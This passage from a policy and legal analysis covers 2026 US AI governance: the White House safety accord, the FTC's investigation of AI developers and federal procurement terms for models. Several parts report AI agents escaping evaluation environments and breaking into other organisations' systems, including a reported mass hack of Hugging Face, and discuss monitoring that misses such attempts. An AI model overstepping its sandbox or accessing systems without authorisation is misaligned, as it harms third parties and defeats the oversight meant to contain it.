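Leaving might still be unwise, since a developer already working with CAISI could hope to influence whatever came next. On the day of CAISI's announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. In June, Trump ordered another voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. In August, Axios' *White House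 finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what the scheme contained.

### The White House accord of September 2026

During 2026, several developers disclosed that their models got out of test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes industry self-regulation as Washington's response to these failures.

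The industry wrote much of that response. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huang and administration officials then helped shape the text.

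On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign.

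Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
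2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". That describes its legal status fairly, since it creates no new regulatory requirements. Earlier that day, Trump had promised not to "stifle" the technology. People close to the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, and Amodei said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks,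 Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as finished.

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with Trump's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

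| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

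The last commitment is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies have agreed to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check. This could give an auditor time to warn a company that a draft standard is too vague to test, but it also makes it easier for an auditor to help design the controls and then grade them.

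Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised this conflict of interest a month before the companies agreed to the December deadlines. Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the objection is correct, and the deadlines do not resolve the problem. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

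Suppose a developer hires an auditor on 30 December and limits the work to cyber risks. In March the auditor reports that the company's monitoring misses a third of a model's attempts to reach outside systems. Managers dispute the method, the board committee accepts a partial fix, and the company releases the model in April. It has an internal team, an external auditor and a committee that met, so it could plausibly claim to have kept every promise. Its customers and the government might never hear about the finding. Under the CAISI agreements, by contrast, government staff test the model themselves, so officials would at least know the results of their own tests.

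Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, suit each company's role in the industry, and allow the public to verify them. The accord does better than the 2023 promises in some ways. It focuses on companies that train and deploy frontier models, provides for an outside auditor of the controls, and now has dates. But it still gives no test of success, and the public has no way to check the results.

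### Why companies sign and what a breach costs

Signing requires little change from a company that already does most of what it is promising. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. A company that helps write the text can also steer it towards terms it finds acceptable, and this matters more if Congress later uses the text as a model.

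The companies also need public goodwill. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. Local opposition to data centres has spread in both parties. Trump said the executives had also agreed to support schools or help reduce energy costs in affected communities.

The president also has a good deal of leverage over these companies, because the agencies under him buy their products, control their exports and can investigate them. Anthropic had more reason than most to show it could cooperate, because Hegseth had given it an ultimatum seven months earlier. But the accord sets no penalty for staying out, and Microsoft and Amazon stayed out even though both sell cloud computing to the government.

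No agency can fine a signatory for breaching the accord, and signatories have no licence that an agency could revoke. The most immediate consequence of a breach is embarrassment, and only if the breach becomes known. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice under its existing statute. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer soft wording, since it is much harder to show that a company never aimed to hold a meeting than that it failed to hold one.

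The political damage could be greater. A public breach would help members of Congress who want binding rules, and it might lead the president to use a contract or an export control instead. One company's breach could also bring regulation on its rivals, so companies have some reason to press each other to comply. But they can do so only if they know about a breach, and companies do not usually show competitors their audit reports.

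### Arguments for and against relying on promises

One argument for voluntary commitments is their speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week. By contrast, after Biden's October 2023 order, BIS took almost a year to propose its reporting rule and never finished it. But the companies could sign this quickly partly because the text was a page long and left the difficult questions open. Setting dates took another two months, and most of the auditing has not started.

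Developers also know more than officials about how their models fail. The accord's language on hacking follows incidents that the companies found and disclosed, and CAISI's evaluations depend on engineers willing to prepare a model without its safeguards. But a company can use the same knowledge to choose tests it expects to pass. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" because it depends on the companies' intentions matching the public interest. A statute could also draw on developers' knowledge by requiring them to disclose it.

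Voluntary promises can test requirements before they become law. Companies promised red-teaming and better protection for model weights in July 2023, and three months later Biden's order required them to report on both. The accord's text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Promises can also delay legislation by letting officials say that they have dealt with the problem. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The record so far favours neither view, because Biden's order lasted less than 15 months and Congress has not turned any of these promises into a statute.

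Critics complain most often about vague terms. Some vagueness is defensible, because companies with different products need room to experiment and a promise can become more precise over time, as the December deadlines show. But the commitments should still define success. As Wang and colleagues argue, a government can let companies choose their methods and still say what evidence would satisfy it.

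Other critics think no wording would be enough without a penalty. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told CGTN (2026) in June that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases.

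Companies sometimes act cautiously without being forced to. CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations without the power to compel any of them, and the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But a company gives up much less by agreeing to a test than by abandoning a product. OpenAI also applied its own standards and could reverse its decision. No company is publicly known to have abandoned a profitable release because an outside evaluator objected and the company had promised to listen.

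The accord's auditors are meant to answer the complaint that nobody outside the companies checks their work. The companies will pay the auditors, but this does not disqualify them, since companies also pay their financial auditors and investors still rely on the results. But as Desai points out, the financial auditing profession spent decades building standards of competence and independence, and AI auditing has no settled equivalent. The six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and could draw up rules for auditors there, though the companies would then be writing the rules for the people who check them.

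## The Federal Trade Commission's investigations of AI companies

The FTC can enforce some of these promises without a new statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938, mainly to stop false advertising, but they are broad enough that the FTC has since applied them to websites, phone apps and facial recognition.

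### When a safety promise becomes a claim to consumers

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

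The FTC built most of its privacy enforcement on this test. No general federal law requires companies to have a privacy policy, but many published one, and the FTC treated a broken policy as a false statement to customers. It took the same approach to security claims. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for video calls while keeping keys that could have let the company access the calls. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme that outside assessors would check every two years.

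The FTC may be able to enforce a developer's claims about AI safety if they reach consumers. A promise made only to the White House is a weak basis for a case because it was not made to potential customers. The case is stronger if the company repeats the promise on its website or in a sales pitch.

Suppose a lab sells a coding assistant to businesses and states on its security page that it monitors all the AI agents running inside the lab. It actually monitors the agents its staff use for daily work but not those in training runs, which make up a third of the total. The statement is false, and a reasonable business customer would take the word "all" literally. It makes no difference whether the marketing team believed the statement.

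Most of the dispute would be about materiality. The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to buyers, but the lab could try to rebut this by arguing that its customers care about how the assistant behaves on their own systems, not what happens during training. That argument would fail if unmonitored agents could reach customers' code, or if sales staff had used the claim to win contracts. It would be more persuasive if the claim had appeared only in a technical paper for other researchers.

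If the FTC won, its order would at least forbid the lab to misrepresent its monitoring. The lab could comply either by monitoring the remaining agents or by changing "all" to "most" in its claim. Deception law punishes a false claim more readily than a missing safeguard, so a cautious lawyer may advise a developer to publish less. Laws that require developers to publish their safety plans, such as California's 2025 law, make it harder to avoid liability by staying silent.

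### When a practice is unfair

The ban on unfair practices applies even if a company has promised nothing. Since 1994 the statute has defined a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this test against a hotel company whose poor security had let hackers steal guests' card details.

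AI agents that break into other companies' systems raise a similar problem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice" (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Private parties cannot sue under section 5 itself, but the FTC could make a similar accusation.

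Some parts of that case would be easy to prove. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided an attack they knew nothing about, and the link between OpenAI and the damage is more direct than in Wyndham, where outsiders did the hacking. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, not just embarrassment or repair costs for a platform. OpenAI could answer that testing what agents can do in a cyberattack helps protect everyone later. The FTC might reply that a properly sealed test could have provided the same benefit.

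The unfairness test fits the largest feared harms less well. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps someone build a weapon may be a serious concern, but it is hard to call that chance an injury the release is "likely to cause".

### What the FTC can demand and order

The FTC investigates suspected violations mainly through civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. They can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone likely to have relevant information, including people the FTC does not suspect. A company can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce it. Judges usually do so if the subject is within the agency's authority and the request is reasonably relevant and not too vague.

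Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to file reports about their business even when it suspects no violation. In January 2024 it used this power to study investments and partnerships involving Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies. In September 2025 it asked seven companies how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. These studies can lead to a public report, an enforcement case, or both.

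Most enforcement cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts obligations, usually for 20 years and without admitting wrongdoing. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, which can add up quickly for a service with many users. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an earlier privacy order. A consent order can therefore function somewhat like a licence, because it sets detailed conditions on one company's business and penalties for breaking them.

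Unlike a licensing agency, the FTC cannot require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. It can ask a judge for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, but it would have to identify a deceptive or unfair practice, not just point to the model's general capabilities. It has more power over a product after a violation. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete algorithms it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

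The FTC also has trouble getting money from a company that breaks section 5 for the first time. For decades it asked federal courts to make companies repay customers as part of an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously ended this in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), which overturned a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender. The FTC can still seek repayment if a company broke one of its specific rules. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer with no previous order against it could mislead customers about its monitoring and pay no federal fine, though states can sue under their own consumer protection laws.

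### The 2026 investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called this the first official US regulatory action over rogue AI agents. Constantin reports that the agency was examining whether the companies had broken the FTC Act.

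Officials gave different accounts of when the investigation began. An FTC spokesperson said it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told the New York Post that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago" and before the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI had disclosed that incident in July, about ten weeks earlier. The official Reuters quoted said only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the hack made the matter more urgent. Some inquiry probably existed by early summer and grew after the incidents became public.

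The FTC sent its first confirmed demands, each more than 50 pages long, to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that they sought marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC could use these to compare what each company told customers with what it did, as a deception case requires. The marketing materials would be much less useful if the FTC only wanted to know whether the models were dangerous. A spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

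On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed the investigation also covers METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The FTC Act generally does not apply to genuine nonprofits, so METR is probably more useful as a witness than as a target. An outside evaluator may know about weaknesses that a developer left out of its public statements. However, developers may share less with evaluators if the FTC can obtain what the evaluators learn.

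OpenAI said that safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". According to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the early reports on the subpoenas included no statement from Anthropic. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models, and that the company would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

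### The president's control of the Commission

Congress designed the FTC to have some independence from the White House. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935, in Humphrey's Executor v. United States. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

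On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them on behalf of the United States. He concluded that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise this power because the Constitution gives it to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

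A president can now tell the commissioners to open, drop or settle an investigation of an AI company, and can fire them if they refuse, but cannot tell a judge how to decide any resulting case.

The ruling may change little in practice. The law firm Weil observes that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement. The case of Rytr, an AI writing tool, illustrates this. In 2024 the FTC imposed a consent order on its maker because customers could use the tool to generate fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the Commission cancelled the order, citing Trump's plan to remove obstacles to AI. Weil suggests that the old protection may mainly have given commissioners from the party out of power a voice. If a case against a developer were weak or politically motivated, a dissenting commissioner could have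 publicly explained why.

### Whether the investigation is enforcement or pressure

The FTC presents its investigation as consumer protection, and the cyberattacks both companies had disclosed give it good grounds. House Democrats had pressed the companies for answers in August, so the concern was bipartisan. Congress also intended section 5, an old and general law, to apply to new products. Trump has said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for any harm they cause.

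Anthropic's complaint of disproportionate scrutiny suggests another interpretation, that officials are using the FTC to discipline companies that displease them. Curi described the subpoenas as one of several steps the administration had taken "to show a firm hand". Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Days before the subpoenas, the task force told the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately, in response to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. A presidential task force has no subpoena power of its own, but Ferguson's commission does, and a company that receives requests from both may find it hard to treat the task force's as optional.

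Ferguson has also spoken publicly about the companies under investigation. He suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests carry out real hacks, and he accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. These remarks could help a company argue that he had already made up his mind, but they do not make the investigation baseless. A company might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still overstate its own safeguards.

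The investigation's timing is weaker evidence of pressure than it looks. By every official account, the investigation began before the White House accord, though it became public a day after it. The FTC had been saying since September that it would question executives, though its demands for testimony reached Anthropic on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, which counts against the idea that the FTC was pursuing Anthropic alone.

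The FTC's choice of companies is harder to assess. Meta had also disclosed incidents with its models, but by 26 October the FTC had publicly confirmed subpoenas only to OpenAI and Anthropic, and had named only Anthropic as a recipient of demands for testimony. The FTC said that more organisations would receive demands later. If companies with similar incidents and closer ties to the White House never receive them, the claim of selective treatment will be much stronger.

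A developer that suspects retaliation can go to court. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the agency was probably punishing it for its reporting. The government appealed. Media Matters could point to specific speech that officials disliked, and a developer would need comparable evidence. The developer would also have to explain why the FTC had no legitimate interest in agents that had broken into other organisations' computers.

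## Government contracts as a way to set terms for AI models

A department that buys a developer's model can set terms without alleging any violation, whereas the FTC has to show that the developer broke the law before it can impose a remedy. In Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940), steelmakers objected to minimum wages that the government required of its suppliers. The Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, may decide "those with whom it will deal" and on what terms. An agency can therefore turn down a model that gives poor answers or comes with too many restrictions, even though Congress has passed no law about either.

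A developer can also refuse to sell to the government. In 2018, after employees protested, Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The Defense Production Act is the main exception to this right to refuse, which is partly why Hegseth's threat to use it drew so much attention.

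The government's remedies under a contract are narrower than a regulator's. Federal contracts usually let the government terminate "for convenience", meaning it can stop buying at any time and pay for the work already done. If the supplier has broken its promises, the government can terminate for default. The supplier may then owe money, and other agencies may hold the default against it when it bids for their work.

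### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). A developer could still attach its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and Anthropic attached its own.

In an AI strategy memorandum in January 2026, Hegseth set out to remove such policies. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*). He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for military force in general, with no higher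 standard for machines.

The government's best argument is that it, rather than its supplier, should decide how the military uses a model. Congress and the courts set limits on the military, and voters can remove a president who misuses it, while a supplier's executives answer to their investors. A commander also needs to know that the company will not cut off a model during an operation because it has reinterpreted its policy.

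But much of the relevant law is older than the technology. For example, agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts once had to read such records themselves, which limited how many people they could follow. A model removes most of that limit without any change in the law. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, adds that the "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government, even though the same Pentagon memorandum treats testing and evaluation as obstacles that officials may waive.

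In June, Trump adopted a similar policy for the military and intelligence agencies in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that he ordered agencies to terminate contracts, for default or for convenience, with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The government could easily defend a termination for convenience, but it would have more difficulty establishing default, since a company that never promised unlimited use does not break its contract by refusing to allow it.

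### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok model in classified systems in February 2026. Until then Claude had been the only model available there, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired without Anthropic giving way.

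OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main contract language. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits that mostly restate existing rules. For instance, the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. This limit doesn't apply where no such rule exists.

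After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added firmer wording on 2 March. The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them through commercially bought personal data. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. These additions go further than "any lawful use" alone, because buying personal data can be legal. But the words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave room to dispute whether the ban covers information on Americans that the military gathers while looking for something else.

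OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later relaxes them. The published text only partly supports this. Its testing requirement cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but its promise about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to revise that policy soon. The Intercept (2026) noted that neither side would release the contract itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether another clause specifies which version applies. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that some observers thought the safeguards might be ineffective because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

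OpenAI relies more on technical control. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and involves its own security-cleared engineers. If the Pentagon tried to use a model for surveillance, OpenAI might notice and block the request.

Google gave up more of this control when it signed a deal in April allowing its models to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source saying both sides agreed the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the source said Google has no veto over how the government uses them. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*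 (2026). Google and OpenAI therefore state similar limits, but OpenAI appears to have kept more ways to enforce them in practice. Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time the company went ahead.

### The "woke AI" order

Trump used civilian purchasing to influence what models say. On 23 July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". First, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Second, it must be ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A developer can therefore meet part of the second principle through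 disclosure.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires every new contract for a language model to address the principles. Agencies must at least request the developer's acceptable use policy, technical documentation such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They can also ask for more, including the results of bias tests and any changes the developer made to comply with non-federal regulation, which would include state AI laws.

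Vought's guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. It advises agencies not to demand model weights where possible, and it does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. Under the guidance, agencies should make the requirements material terms of the contract, so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok objected in Lawfare that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. A developer that already publishes a model card may have little extra to do. The greater uncertainty is over who decides whether an answer is ideological, which the guidance leaves mostly to each agency.

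### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use, so its standard terms apply across much of the civilian government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause released in March, combined the two policies. A contractor would have to license its AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require retraining or changes to the weights. But developers train many refusals into the weights, so it was unclear how a vendor should handle those.

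The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would override conflicting commercial terms, including those of a developer that had not signed the contract. A small contractor that built a benefits chatbot on Claude or GPT under the developer's standard online agreement would be promising the government unrestricted use of a model whose terms it had no power to change. The draft also departed from agencies' usual practice of buying commercial software under the licence that other customers get, provided it is lawful and meets their needs.

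ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the licence, and GSA dropped it in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the redraft limited the government's use to the purposes of each contract and to features the vendor already sold. The PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles government data rather than who built the model, and GSA largely adopted this for subcontractors.

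GSA issued a final version at the end of September, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes. The main changes were these:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Model must be neutral and not favour "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion | Similar duty, without mentioning diversity | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
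| Foreign models | Banned, including foreign components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Contractor pays, with no cap | Capped, and owed only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

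The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms. The clause also gives the government some useful information about safety. For example, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards.

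Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language (Will, 2026). She called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Others were more guarded. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still try to coerce vendors, but with less opportunity than under the earlier drafts.

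### How much the sales are worth

These terms have force only if developers want the government's business, and the direct revenue is small. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Its Pentagon agreement would add at most 1% to that if the full $200 million were spent in one year. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, and its two-year agreement, with the same $200 million limit, was worth at most about 0.7% of that a year. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which takes in about $400 billion a year, $200 million is 0.05%. The agreement could have mattered much more to xAI, whose sales were far smaller.

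Civilian sales were worth even less at first because the companies charged almost nothing. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists prices of $1 per user for Claude and $0.47 per agency for Gemini. If all of the roughly two million federal civilian employees had taken Claude at that price, Anthropic would have earned about $2 million. In October Anthropic switched to charging by use, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase, so the sums may grow.

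No leading developer would go bankrupt by giving up federal contracts. Their interest in this work probably has more to do with future military spending, prestige and good relations with a president who has other ways to hurt them. A security label that drives away private customers can also cost a developer far more than a cancelled contract. And the government does not always act as one buyer. GSA signed its October deal with Anthropic while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

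### How far a president can go through contracts

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, which aims at an "economical and efficient" system. Presidents have used this power for goals well beyond price. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld President Jimmy Carter's requirement that contractors follow wage and price guidelines meant to slow inflation. The judges accepted that lower inflation could reduce the government's costs and required only a sufficiently close link between the policy and efficient purchasing.

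The same court found a limit in Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996). President Bill Clinton had barred agencies from doing business with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. He argued that such companies had worse labour relations and so were less reliable suppliers. The court held that the order conflicted with federal labour law, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. It also rejected the claim that Clinton was acting only as a customer, because the order would change how thousands of companies treated their workers, even on jobs unrelated to the government. In 2002 the court upheld President George W. Bush's order on union agreements in construction, which applied only to projects the government paid for.

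In 2021 Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that healthy workers miss fewer days and finish contracts on time. Appeals courts in Cincinnati, Atlanta and New Orleans ruled against the mandate, reasoning in different ways that a law about government purchasing does not let a president manage the health of contractors' employees. Contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, and the courts in Atlanta and New Orleans invoked the major questions doctrine. The appeals court in San Francisco disagreed in 2023 and found the link between vaccination and efficiency close enough. Biden ended the mandate the next month, so the Supreme Court never settled the dispute.

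The "any lawful use" instruction looks fairly safe under these cases. It concerns what the Pentagon may do with a service it pays for, and no statute protects a vendor's usage policy in the way labour law protected the employers in Reich. The Pentagon also has its own contracting powers, so it does not depend on the 1949 Act. The "woke AI" order is defensible as far as it concerns the models that agencies buy. Trump has gone further in other contracting policy, by setting terms for how companies run themselves. In March 2026, according to GSA's summary of Executive Order 14398, he ordered agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in what he considers racially discriminatory diversity programmes.

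If an order required agencies to buy only from developers that submit every new model to CAISI and delay its public release until officials approve, a developer selling one chatbot to the Agriculture Department would have to accept a licensing system for all its products. The government could argue that it needs reliable suppliers. This would resemble the reasoning behind the vaccine mandate, and most of the appeals courts that considered that mandate rejected it. A requirement to test only the version the department was buying would be much easier to defend.

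### Conditions on speech outside the contract

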